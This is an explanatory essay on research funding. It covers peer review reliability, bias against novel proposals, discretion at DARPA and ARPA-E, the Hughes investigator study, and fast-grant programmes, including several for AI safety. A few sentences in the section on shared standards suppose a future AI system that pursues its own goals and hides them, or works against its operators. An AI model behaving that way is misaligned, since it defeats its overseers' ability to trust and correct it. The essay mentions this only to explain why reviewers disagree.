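A grant program that funds a sixth of its applicants is about as selective as the 16 percent row. Its reviewers probably have a harder job than conference reviewers, because they must judge a plan rather than finished results.

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, warn against treating agreement between committees as the goal. Two committees that chose papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly but choose badly. Since reviewers will make mistakes anyway, it may be better for committees to make different ones, so that no type of paper is rejected everywhere.

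### Whether reviewers mark down novelty

Random disagreement among reviewers would hurt novel and ordinary proposals equally, so the argument for ARPA-style funding also depends on panels being biased against new ideas.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested how reviewers treat novel work in a real grant competition for endocrine disease research at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers reviewed 15 of the 150 proposals, chosen at random, which made 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

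Reviewers were harsher on work close to their own. Those who knew a proposal's subject best scored it about one point lower on a ten-point scale than those who knew it least. Because reviewers were assigned at random, this is about as strong as causal evidence gets in this field. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws, and they found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own careers.

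One study measured novelty by having a librarian label each proposal with standard medical index terms, then counting how many pairs of those terms had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel fifth of proposals got lower scores. Below that level, a little more novelty raised the score, so reviewers seemed to like new ideas up to a point.

The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on expertise because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. After adjusting for the applicant's record, the topic, the proposal's length and several other features, Boudreau and colleagues estimated a penalty of about 2.7 points for the most novel proposals relative to the least novel. Without these adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals really are less promising on average.

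Whether novel projects are worse bets depends partly on how much the funder cares about rare successes. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed the citations of 1,056,936 papers published in 2001. They called a paper novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together (11 percent of papers), and highly novel if it ranked in the top 1 percent of its field on this measure. Over 14 years, highly novel papers had 40 percent higher odds of being among the most cited 1 percent in their field. They were also less predictable, with citation counts 15 percent more spread out.

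The advantage is modest. If an ordinary paper has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a hit, a highly novel paper has a chance of about 1.4 in 100. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top cited in their first three years, and they appeared in journals with lower impact factors. A funder who judges applicants by recent citations will therefore undervalue people who do this kind of work. Wang and colleagues studied only papers that had been funded and published, so they couldn't see the proposals that panels had rejected.

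### Why averages favor safe proposals

Averaging reviewers' scores can favor safe work even when the reviewers have nothing against novelty. On a scale where 10 is best, a proposal that excites two reviewers and strikes a third as misguided might get 9, 9 and 3. A solid proposal that no reviewer finds outstanding might get 7, 7 and 8. The averages are 7.0 and 7.3, so a funder with money for one grant would pick the solid proposal.

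Whether averaging reviewers' scores is a mistake depends on what the scores mean. Suppose a 9 means a 10 percent chance of a major advance, a 7 or 8 means 2 percent, and a 3 means no chance. If each reviewer is equally likely to be right, the divisive proposal has a 6.7 percent chance of a major advance and the solid one has 2 percent. A funder who cares mostly about major advances should strongly prefer the divisive proposal. Averaging gives the step from 7 to 9 the same weight as the step from 3 to 5, though the first matters far more to this funder.

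There are good reasons to average scores, though. The reviewer who gave the 3 may be the only one who noticed that the method can't work. When scores are as noisy as Forscher and colleagues found, some of the gap between a 9 and a 3 is luck, and averaging reduces its effect. A funder who always went by the highest single score would fund many proposals that had just happened to get a generous reviewer.

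### Whether scores predict results

Peer review is best at prediction. An analysis of more than 130,000 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 compared each grant's score with its later output, controlling for field, year and the applicant's past record. A score one standard deviation worse, about 10 percentile points, was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers and 14 percent fewer patents. The link was somewhat stronger for papers among the most cited 0.1 percent than for citations in general, which counts against the view that panels systematically miss breakthroughs.

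Fang and colleagues (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20 percent, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in output. If NIH had funded only the best-scoring half of these grants, it would have funded 58 percent of those that turned out to be in the top half for citations, compared with 50 percent if it had chosen at random. Of the grants with the best possible percentile, 17 percent never produced a citation.

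The two analyses are compatible because reviewers can tell a strong application from a mediocre one but can barely rank the strong ones. Cortes and Lawrence found the same with papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014, concluding that the review process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers". Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, those with higher scores tended to get more citations.

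The grant data can't settle the claim about breakthroughs because they include only grants that NIH funded. If panels rejected a great idea in 1990 and nobody else funded it, it would have produced no citations.

Reviewers' closeness to the work also affects their predictions. Li (2013) linked almost 100,000 NIH applications to the committees that judged them. If closeness brings knowledge, having a reviewer in their own area should help good applicants and hurt weak ones. If it brings bias, reviewers should favor or punish work in their area regardless of its quality. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), found both effects, with the benefit of expertise slightly outweighing the harm from bias. A funder who insists on impartial reviewers may therefore choose worse projects.

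This seems to conflict with the medical school experiment, where closeness lowered scores, but the settings differed. Reviewers at the medical school didn't know whose work they were reading, while NIH reviewers do, and Li studied how NIH reviewers treated their own areas. Li told the American Economic Association that a field that looks clubby may discourage a student from a minority group or a rural college from entering it. The case for trusting an insider depends on the same tradeoff between knowledge and bias, but in a single person.

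### When a field lacks shared standards

Boudreau and colleagues take the idea of a paradigm from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is a consensus about which questions are worth asking, which methods suit them and what an answer would look like. Endocrinologists largely have one, so even when they disagree about a proposal, they agree about what it is trying to do.

AI safety researchers agree on much less. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by researchers from several countries, sorts the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them once they are in use. Two people could sign a list that broad and still disagree about most of the proposals under it. Someone who mainly fears that a future system will pursue its own goals and hide them will want research on detecting deception, while someone more worried about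 what criminals will do with AI will want models that refuse dangerous requests, and may regard hidden goals as speculation.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as progress. Redwood Research works on control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if the model is working against the people who run it. One reviewer may consider this the most practical safety work because it doesn't require solving alignment first. Another may expect the safeguards to fail against a model much smarter than their designers, and so learn little from a success with today's models.

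In March 2025, two groups of interpretability researchers judged similar tools by different standards. Google DeepMind's team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into separate concepts, did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. The team cut back its work on them. That same month, Anthropic published research that used closely related tools to trace how a model reached its answers. A reviewer who cared about practical performance would have given a proposal for more such work a low score, but one who cared about explaining the model might have given it a high score.

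In a field without shared standards, the choice of reviewers largely determines which research gets funded. Three reviewers who all worry about hidden goals in AI models will agree with each other, while a mixed panel will give many proposals scores like 9, 9 and 3, which do badly when averaged. AI safety researchers differ most on whether a problem is important, and Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers judge significance badly even in established medical fields.

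In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review, but they had no settled criteria and were unsure what to flag. Among the papers assigned to two committees, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22. They agreed on only 3.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers' disagreement varies only modestly by field. In Norway, disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and natural sciences, but the gap was only about 13 percent of the average level. An earlier Austrian study that Hesselberg and colleagues cite found reviewers more consistent in the humanities than in the biosciences. But the humanities have had a long time to settle what a good historian or philologist does, and AI safety is young, so its reviewers may disagree more than these findings suggest.

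A lone program manager also has a view about hidden goals and sparse autoencoders, and will apply it to every grant. The manager's decisions will be more consistent than a panel's, but Cortes and Lawrence point out that decisions can be consistent and still wrong.

### AI-written proposals and the load on reviewers

Review panels are best at removing weak proposals, and AI is making weak proposals harder to spot. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026) reports that only about 5 percent of proposals in one funding competition now fall below its 70 percent quality threshold, down from about 20 percent in previous years. Bulla and Mikula attribute the drop to AI-assisted writing, which lets applicants produce polished text however weak the science. Because nearly all proposals now pass the threshold with similar scores, small differences in taste decide which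 ones are funded.

The volume of applications is a separate problem. NIH panels discuss only about a third of them, and a few reviewers' early scores decide the rest. A proposal with two supporters and one strong critic could easily miss the discussion where its supporters might have defended it.

More submissions don't always make decisions worse, though. NeurIPS received 1,678 papers in 2014 and 9,122 in 2021, when it needed more than 8,000 reviewers, but its committees were about equally consistent in both years. Researchers didn't yet have chatbots to write with in either year.

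### Choosing and scoring reviewers differently

A funder who accepts all this evidence could still keep peer review and change how it works. It could use more reviewers, though 12 for each proposal would be a lot of unpaid reading. Some funders are trying distributed peer review, in which applicants score one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows as fast as the number of proposals. Reviewers work alone, so a dominant personality can't sway them as in a panel meeting, according to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025). But each reviewer sees only a few proposals. Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review* describes a trial with four or five per reviewer and concludes that selection for funding is "fundamentally unstable" and involves a lot of luck.

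If luck already decides which proposals get funded, a funder could use it openly through a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws at random from the rest. Pier and colleagues recommended this after their NIH study, according to UW–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, and Bulla and Mikula recommend it because of AI-written proposals. Fang and colleagues suggest having reviewers identify the top 20 percent and drawing among those. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

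The evidence for lotteries is mostly indirect. Fang and colleagues' numbers imply that a funder would lose very little by choosing at random among the strongest applications, and would save reviewers the time they now spend separating them. Forscher and colleagues cite simulations in which lotteries speed up discovery by funding projects that reviewers would have passed over. It's harder to find a funder that ran a lottery and a panel side by side and compared the discoveries ten years later. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviews the published randomized experiments in working review systems and says peer review has had only "limited causal investigation".

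A lottery also can't help a novel proposal, such as the one scored 9, 9 and 3, if reviewers remove it before the draw. A funder could admit any proposal without a fatal flaw, or any that at least one reviewer rated very highly, but the draw would then include more weak proposals and each good one would have a smaller chance. Someone building an AI safety research program may also want two rival approaches to the same problem, and a random draw might fund both, one or neither.

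Golden tickets are aimed more directly at the divisive proposal. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026), written for a European coalition on research assessment, describes a scheme in which each reviewer gets one ticket per funding call and can use it to fund a proposal whatever the others think. The tickets are meant for work that looks exceptionally promising but that the panel may overlook because it is risky or niche. Either of the reviewers who gave the divisive proposal a 9 could have used a ticket to fund it.

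Each reviewer has only one golden ticket, so using it shows stronger support than a high score, which a reviewer can give to any number of proposals. The scheme also suits a field with rival schools of thought, since a minority on the panel can get something funded without first persuading the majority. As with lotteries, the case for golden tickets rests more on argument than on evidence about results. One reviewer's opinion has a reliability of perhaps 0.2 or 0.3, so many tickets will go to proposals that a second reviewer would not have picked. Rules on conflicts of interest would also have to be stricter than for an ordinary vote, because no other reviewer's score can cancel out a favor to a friend.

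## Evidence on whether discretion produces better research

A program manager can fund proposals without other reviewers' agreement, so the doubts about any single reviewer's opinion apply to the manager too. Supporters of ARPA-style funding answer that insiders pick well and that good people do better work when left alone. One study by economists stands out on each claim. However, a committee chose the scientists in the study of research freedom, and the managers in the study of discretion supervised their grantees closely, so neither study is evidence for the other claim.

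### Hughes investigators and similar NIH grantees

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) measured the effect of trusting grantees by comparing Hughes investigators with similar scientists funded by NIH grants. Manso had worked out mathematically which contracts get people to try a new approach instead of repeating one that works. Under such a contract, the funder tolerates early failure, rewards long-run success, and gives good feedback along the way. The funder also promises not to drop someone after a bad start, even if dropping them would look sensible by then, because a researcher who expects to be dropped will stick to what already works.

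The Hughes program of the 1990s fitted this well. Appointments usually lasted five years, with the same two-year phase-out as today, while a standard NIH grant came up for renewal after three to five years. The first Hughes review was lenient. It ended about 15 percent of appointments, and a scientist's output had no measurable effect on the result. The second review ended 28 percent, and output did affect the result.

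Hughes picks scientists who already excel, so comparing its investigators with ordinary biologists would prove little about the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes such as the Searle and Pew scholarships. Similar juries had picked the prize winners in similar fields, but the prizes were small and couldn't be renewed, so the winners still needed NIH money.

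They then estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from highly cited papers, NIH funding, gender, degree and type of laboratory, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Hughes appointees. They dropped four investigators whose records were too strong to match and 45 prize winners with almost no chance of appointment. Their preferred estimate compares how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any constant difference in talent.

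Hughes investigators published 39 percent more papers than one would expect from the comparison group. They published 55 percent more papers in the top 5 percent by citations and 97 percent more in the top 1 percent. Their papers' keywords were newer and overlapped less with their earlier work, and a wider range of journals cited them. The two groups looked alike for about three years after appointment, and the Hughes group pulled ahead only after four or five, so a funder who checked at the end of a three-year grant would have missed the difference.

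Hughes investigators also had about 35 percent more "flops", which Azoulay and colleagues define as papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited paper from before the appointment. They take this as a sign of riskier bets, since a jury that had merely picked rising stars should have got more hits without more flops. But much of the rise in flops could come from volume, because the same method of estimation shows that Hughes investigators published about 26 percent more papers overall.

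### What selection and money could explain

Azoulay and colleagues had no list of the runners-up for Hughes appointments. Weighting can balance the traits they measured, but the Hughes jury also read each finalist's plans in depth and may have recognized people who were about to try something new. In that case, part of the jump in highly cited papers would have happened anyway. It is less likely that the results reflect adventurous scientists seeking out Hughes money, because scientists couldn't apply directly and each university could nominate only a few candidates.

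A second rival explanation is that Hughes investigators had larger budgets. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH grantees. Azoulay and colleagues answer that really creative ideas may be scarce, so extra money would buy fewer and fewer of them, and that a bigger budget doesn't by itself explain a change of topic. This is a reasonable answer on whether freedom affects scientists' behavior, but the study doesn't settle whether a donor with a fixed sum would do more good with one large award or three ordinary ones.

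Azoulay and colleagues also can't say how much each part of the program contributed. Investigators got time, money, freedom, yearly meetings with their peers, and detailed criticism from a panel of leading scientists. The paper warns that the feedback might get worse if the program grew and that less exceptional scientists might respond differently. A donor who gives AI safety researchers unrestricted money for two years, with little feedback, would be copying one part of the Hughes award for less than half the time the award took to show an effect.

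### How ARPA-E's directors used their discretion

The evidence on trust in the program manager comes mainly from the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US Department of Energy agency modeled on DARPA. Congress authorized it in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. Its program directors are technical experts who serve three-year terms and do the job of DARPA's program managers. The agency's head formally makes the awards but nearly always follows the program directors' recommendations.

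ARPA-E asks outside experts to score every full proposal, then lets its directors ignore the scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, could therefore work out which proposals would have won funding if reviewers' scores had decided. They studied 1,216 proposals submitted to targeted programs between 2009 and 2015, of which 31 percent won funding. Most had two to four reviews, each scored from 1 to 5. If a program made nine awards, they called any funded proposal outside the nine highest average scores "promoted".

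By this measure, 55 percent of the completed projects were promoted. If the directors had ignored the scores, the share would have been about 69 percent, so they gave the scores a little weight. An extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of funding by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under strict ranking.

The directors differed a lot in how often they overrode the scores. Consultants for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) put the share of projects chosen against the scores at 49 percent overall, and at about 30 to 91 percent in individual programs.

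ARPA-E's directors favored proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported. Between two proposals with the same average score, they were more likely to fund the one on which reviewers disagreed, and they tended to pick a divisive proposal over a solid one with a higher average. Once Goldstein and Kearney accounted for a proposal's highest score, its lowest score made no detectable difference to whether it was funded.

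They also favored proposals that a reviewer had called "creative" over others with the same average score. This finding is shakier because only 2 percent of reviews used the word, and it was one of 15 words that Goldstein and Kearney tried.

In interviews, directors said they also departed from the ranking because they wanted several routes to the same target. A program on batteries for electric cars, for example, funded new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium. A reviewer who reads a handful of proposals can't see that the program already has four of one kind and none of another.

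### How the promoted projects did

Goldstein and Kearney followed 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015 and had received $393 million in total. About 45 percent had produced a publication, 42 percent a patent application, and 32 percent some sign of commercial interest, such as private investment or a new company. Promoted projects did about as well as the ones reviewers had liked. The clearest exception was projects promoted despite a very low score from one reviewer, which were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

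With only 165 projects, the finding that promoted projects did "about as well" is imprecise. For patent applications, the estimates are compatible with promoted projects doing anywhere from 20 points worse to 25 points better. The outcomes also date from within six years of the agency's first awards, and a large effect on the energy system would take decades to appear.

Even taken at face value, the result has two possible explanations. The directors may have had real insight and found proposals that were better than their scores. Or the scores may have had little to do with results among these proposals, in which case anyone could have picked proposals from below the cutoff, even by lottery, and done no worse. The evidence from NIH, where scores barely predict which strong applications will do best, makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. Telling the two apart would require knowing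 what became of the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down and the low-scoring ones they left alone, and Goldstein and Kearney could not observe either.

The study is evidence against the fear that directors who overrule experts will waste most of the money. Evidence from settings other than research is less favorable to individual judgment. In a 2015 study cited by the National Academies, Hoffman and colleagues found that employees hired at a manager's discretion despite a low score on a job test left sooner than those who had scored higher.

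The National Academies found "no signs that ARPA-E is failing" and advised against reforming it. About half of the projects had published results, 13 percent had patents, and a quarter had received further funding. But the committee said that no assessment after six years could reach a strong conclusion unless an agency was doing very badly, and that the data didn't allow a comparison with other uses of the money. The report's summary cites "strong and consistent evidence" that projects chosen with discretion do at least as well as others. In the chapter behind it, the committee reports only that it found no evidence of poorer outcomes, and that too few projects had been completed for regression analysis.

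The two assessments aren't independent either. Goldstein and Kearney began their work as consultants to the National Academies, using the same records. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

Critics have also questioned whether ARPA-E's money made a difference. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that too many early grants went to companies that had already raised private money for similar technology, according to The Independent's *Donald Trump’s plan to scrap key climate change research institute condemned*. Counts of patents and papers can't show whether the grants made a difference, because they include work that companies would have done anyway.

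### NSF and DARPA money at the same university

Piore, Colatat and Reynolds compared research funders in a chapter of Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham's *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*. They linked every outside research award at MIT between 1997 and 2008 to patents and start-up companies. From preliminary figures, they concluded that DARPA did better than any other agency on all their measures.

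| MIT awards, 1997–2008 | DARPA | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of awards | 519 | 2,988 | 2,645 |
| Average award | $2.1 million | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |
| Awards that led to a patent | 12.9% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Funding per patent | $7.1 million | $6.5 million | $21.9 million |
| Awards that supported a start-up | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Funding per start-up | $54.5 million | $83.6 million | $282.5 million |

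The patent and start-up figures don't quite show that discretion produces better research. A DARPA award was about four times as likely as an NSF award to lead to a patent, but it was also nearly four times as large. NSF and the Navy both spent slightly less per patent than DARPA. DARPA produced more start-ups per dollar than NSF, but each agency had only 20. DARPA also funds work closer to practical use than NSF does, which would raise its patent and start-up counts no matter who chose the projects.

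The interviews may be more informative than the table. Piore and colleagues interviewed 22 MIT faculty members, most of whom had received DARPA funding. The faculty members were enthusiastic about the intellectual side of working with DARPA and found NSF dull. Several said that NSF panels cared so much about feasibility that they had to do most of the research before proposing it, so they used each grant to start the work for the next.

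One professor who had served on NSF panels disputed the usual explanation for this. He said the panels were cautious because of their instructions, and that he and his colleagues could rank risky, original proposals if asked. If he is right, a funder could get some of what it wants from a program manager by changing the panel's instructions.

### What managers do besides choosing

DARPA's defenders usually credit its managers with much more than picking good proposals. Fuchs, whose research strongly influenced Piore and colleagues, emphasizes how managers build and maintain networks of researchers. Bonvillian stresses connections between the laboratory and the organizations that will eventually use a technology.

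According to Piore and colleagues, a manager often spends a year or more reading, visiting laboratories and holding workshops before announcing a program, then looks for teams to build its separate components. The teams must attend regular meetings, present unfinished work and comment on each other's. Several MIT professors said that people they met this way, often from another discipline or from industry, had changed the course of their research.

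Contracts often set targets that nobody expects to meet. When a team falls short, the manager and the contract's auditors have to find out what is blocking progress, which Piore and colleagues describe as the purpose of the high targets. Consulting firms with long experience of the agency also train and advise new managers, and they know what was tried before. A donor who hires one brilliant program officer and gives them a budget has copied only part of this system.

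At ARPA-E, teams report every quarter, and their director rates each project green, yellow or red. A National Academies committee found that at least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, usually because the team and the director had learned something. ARPA-E terminated only 25 of 440 projects outright. Most projects changed directors at least once, and the committee found no sign that this hurt them. So if a director's personal insight matters, it probably matters more at the start than in supervision, or else support staff make up for the loss when a director leaves.

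The power to stop work is also what grantees like least. MIT faculty believed that Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001 to 2009, had cut contracts for budget reasons unrelated to the research. Losing a contract mid-project was hardest on doctoral students whose dissertations depended on it, and several professors responded by spreading their funding over more agencies. Faculty doing basic science also struggled with quarterly reports because they often had nothing new to report. Some researchers in a DARPA-style program will likewise seek other funding, since they have to rely on a manager who doesn't fully trust them.

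If the meetings and the shared targets produce most of the benefit, a funder could let a panel choose the teams and still have a manager run the program. Neither the ARPA-E study nor the MIT one can test this, because at both agencies the person who chose the projects also ran them.

### Famous successes and a billion-dollar disappointment

DARPA is best known for the internet, stealth aircraft and GPS. The most thorough evaluation of the agency that Piore and colleagues knew of is a three-volume study by Van Atta and colleagues from 1990 and 1991. It reviews about 40 projects, chosen largely because there were data on them, and they include most of DARPA's best-known projects. Piore and colleagues object that the projects were "selected on the dependent variable", meaning that the evaluators picked cases by their outcome and then looked for the cause.

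Suppose strong managers ran 300 programs and 20 became famous, while panels made 3,000 smaller awards and 200 became famous. The two methods succeeded equally often, but someone who studied only the 20 famous programs would find a strong manager behind every one. Comparing the methods requires data on the failures too. Piore and colleagues asked DARPA for the data to draw up a full list of projects, but the agency refused, saying that the only measure of its success was its contribution to the military mission.

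Stories about panels have the same problem, since nobody collects the ones about scientists who ignored reviewers' advice and got nowhere. Azoulay and colleagues open with Mario Capecchi, whose NIH reviewers advised him in 1980 to drop a plan for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put most of his effort into it anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. The story illustrates reviewers' caution, but the grant that paid for the Nobel-winning work was itself a panel-reviewed project grant.

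DARPA's record includes a large counterexample. In 1983 it launched Strategic Computing, a ten-year program that spent about $1 billion pursuing machine intelligence. The plan was to advance chips, computer architecture and AI software together and demonstrate them in three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system for the Navy. The program had technically strong managers, plenty of money, and a shared problem ambitious enough to organize a whole field, which is most of what DARPA's admirers recommend.

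DARPA's Strategic Computing program didn't come close to achieving machine intelligence. Its historians, Roland and Shiman, credit it with real technical advances but conclude that a common goal wasn't enough to coordinate so many separate projects. Its leaders changed often and disagreed about whether to build up the basic technology or push for applications. In the late 1980s, DARPA's computing office cut AI funding sharply, and the program shifted its emphasis to high-performance computing.

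DARPA's self-driving vehicle was an embarrassment in 1988, but the failure looks less severe now because the money also supported robotics at Carnegie Mellon, which became a center for the research behind today's self-driving cars. Anyone who counts those cars among DARPA's successes should count the earlier vehicle among the costs.

### Agencies that copied DARPA

Attempts to copy DARPA have had mixed results. In 2002 Congress created the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency, with DARPA's name and much of its legal authority. It was part of a new department with urgent needs and spent most of its money on them. It never had DARPA's independence, which proved harder to copy than the name and legal powers, and few people now cite it.

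IARPA, the equivalent for the US intelligence agencies, did better. In 2011 it began a forecasting tournament in which five research teams answered the same questions about world events, and it scored them on accuracy. After two years one team was so far ahead that IARPA dropped the others. This success owed little to a manager's discretion, since any official could have read the scores. The tournament's questions had checkable answers, which many AI safety problems don't have yet.

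ARPA-E falls somewhere between the two. It has kept its independence, but its long-term results are unclear. The health agency ARPA-H, which Congress established in 2022, and Britain's ARIA, which followed a year later, are too young to judge. All of these copies gave program managers discretion on paper, so the differences among them also make it harder to draw a simple lesson from the original ARPA.

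### What one agency's history can't show

Even a complete list of DARPA's projects, failures included, would show only what happened under its own method. To credit the method, we also need to know what the same money would have done under another, which we can't observe. The ARPANET, for example, sent data in small packets that were routed separately through the network, an idea that Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had each developed independently by the mid-1960s. If ARPA had never existed, somebody would probably have built a large packet network eventually. In that case, ARPA's method deserves credit for the years it saved, which might be three or fifteen.

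Besides discretion, ARPA's computing office had rapidly growing budgets, few rival funders, and a new field full of easy discoveries. A competent review panel might also have done well in those conditions. Agencies that Congress models on DARPA tend to get unusual freedom over hiring and contracts, so comparing them with ordinary agencies doesn't isolate the effect of discretion.

A funder could get a much better answer by randomly splitting one pool of proposals between a panel and a program manager, then following every applicant for ten years, including those it didn't fund. Boudreau's 2026 review found few such experiments even on ordinary peer review. ARPA-E's records come closest, because the agency kept its reviewers' scores, but its data don't show what happened to the proposals its directors rejected.

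## Fast Grants and what speed adds

The story of the 20-minute talk that won a million dollars for the ARPANET appeals to people partly because the decision was quick. Speed and trust often go together, but a funder can offer either without the other. Speed is how soon an applicant gets an answer and the money. Trust matters later, when the researcher wants to change the plan. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, decides on *Rapid Grants* applications in about five days, but grantees need its written approval for any material change. The Hughes institute, by contrast, holds a demanding competition and then lets the winners decide how to pursue their research.

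A funder that decides quickly has less time to check an application, so it has to protect itself in other ways, such as keeping the grant small, attaching conditions, or relying on what it already knows about the applicant.

### Covid money in 48 hours

Fast Grants began in March 2020 with a five-minute call between Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). At the time, leading virologists were waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on Covid research. Collison, Cowen and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu opened the program in April.

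The application form took less than 30 minutes to complete. Applicants had to run their own laboratory or research program and already be working on Covid. The organizers expected a few hundred applications at most but received 4,000 serious ones within a week, as they recount in Future (2021), an online magazine from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They eventually received more than 6,000. In 2020 they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, about one for every 23 applications, with an average grant of roughly $190,000. University of Utah Health's *Fast Grants* (2020) lists grant sizes from $10,000 to $500,000.

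Fast Grants gave its first applicants a decision within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks, while NIH usually takes 200 to 600 days. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, read the applications. Each funded project had at least three reviewers, but they didn't have to agree, because the organizers wanted projects that one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding. Each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on the program, or 400 to 800 hours in total. With over 6,000 applications, that is four to eight minutes each, so the reviewers can't have read most of them closely.

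Months of extra deliberation might have added little, since reviewers can barely rank strong proposals anyway. The Fast Grants organizers doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many of their decisions, though they didn't test this by giving the same applications to a slower panel.

Winners had to post their papers openly before peer review and send a one-paragraph update each month. They could move the money to any Covid research. Fast Grants therefore trusted its grantees a good deal, but only within one subject and for a short time. It also didn't depend on an empowered program manager, since several people reviewed each winning application.

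A fast grant saves time only when the project is waiting for money. The organizers funded a number of American trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them.

### What the winners reported

The organizers later surveyed the recipients. Of those who answered, 64 percent said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32 percent said the grant sped it up by "a few months". On science funding in general, 57 percent said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78 percent said they would change their research program "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. With that freedom, 81 percent said they would be more ambitious, 62 percent would work outside their usual field, and 44 percent would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely.

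The organizers don't say how many recipients replied, and people who have just won money tend to think well of the program that gave it. A bigger problem is that winners can only guess what would have happened if they had been rejected. The organizers could have asked the more than 5,000 applicants they rejected. If most of the near misses found other money and did the work anyway, 64 percent is far too high. The organizers concede that most of the winners might have raised the money eventually. They estimate that some quite important work happened perhaps six months sooner, and that the program didn't affect when vaccines arrived.

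One of the better cases is SalivaDirect, a Covid test from Yale that uses saliva instead of a nasal swab. The team couldn't get timely funding from its own School of Public Health, even though Yale's endowment was over $30 billion. The team had a definite plan, and people needed the result immediately.

The 78 percent figure is about trust and has little to do with speed, since it concerns money the scientists already had. It also reflects only what they said they would do, so the Hughes study, which measured what scientists did once they had the freedom, is better evidence.

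### Quick money for AI safety

Several AI safety funders have adopted the idea, some of them also borrowing the name.

| Program | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact rapid grants | up to $20,000 | about 5 days |
| Manifund regrants | usually $5,000 to $50,000 | under a week from recommendation to payment |
| BlueDot Impact seed grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | about 4 weeks |
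| OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants | $100,000 to $2 million | within 4 weeks of the deadline |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $50,000 to $5 million | 2 weeks for the first stage, about 2 months in all |

Larger sums generally take longer, though Coefficient Giving has approved one grant 12 days after the first conversation.

In December 2023, OpenAI announced a $10 million grant program with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as a partner. *Superalignment Fast Grants* invited researchers who had never worked on alignment to study how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It also offered graduate students $150,000 fellowships. OpenAI asked grantees only for a brief email every quarter and public results at the end. But it promised decisions only after a February deadline, so someone who applied in December could have waited about three months.

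Soon afterward, in May 2024, the leaders of the team behind the grants, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team of about 25, Fortune (2024) reported. Some of the money did reach researchers, including Neuronpedia, which makes open-source interpretability tools. OpenAI had hoped to continue the fellowships after the first year if they went well, but the staff who had made that plan were gone. OpenAI has since put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, a British government program, according to UK AISI, which runs it.

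Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, says that Fast Grants was one of its inspirations. It uses regranting, which means giving people budgets to make their own grants. Manifund (2025) announced budgets of at least $100,000 each for AI safety experts. These regrantors can choose projects without a colleague's agreement, though Manifund reviews their recommendations before paying.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants, totaling $2.0 million, for the cycle that ended in mid-2026. About three-quarters were for $10,000 or less, and some paid for a trip to a conference. But more than half of the money went to eight projects. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, received the most, $365,000. One regrantor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave $200,000 of that.

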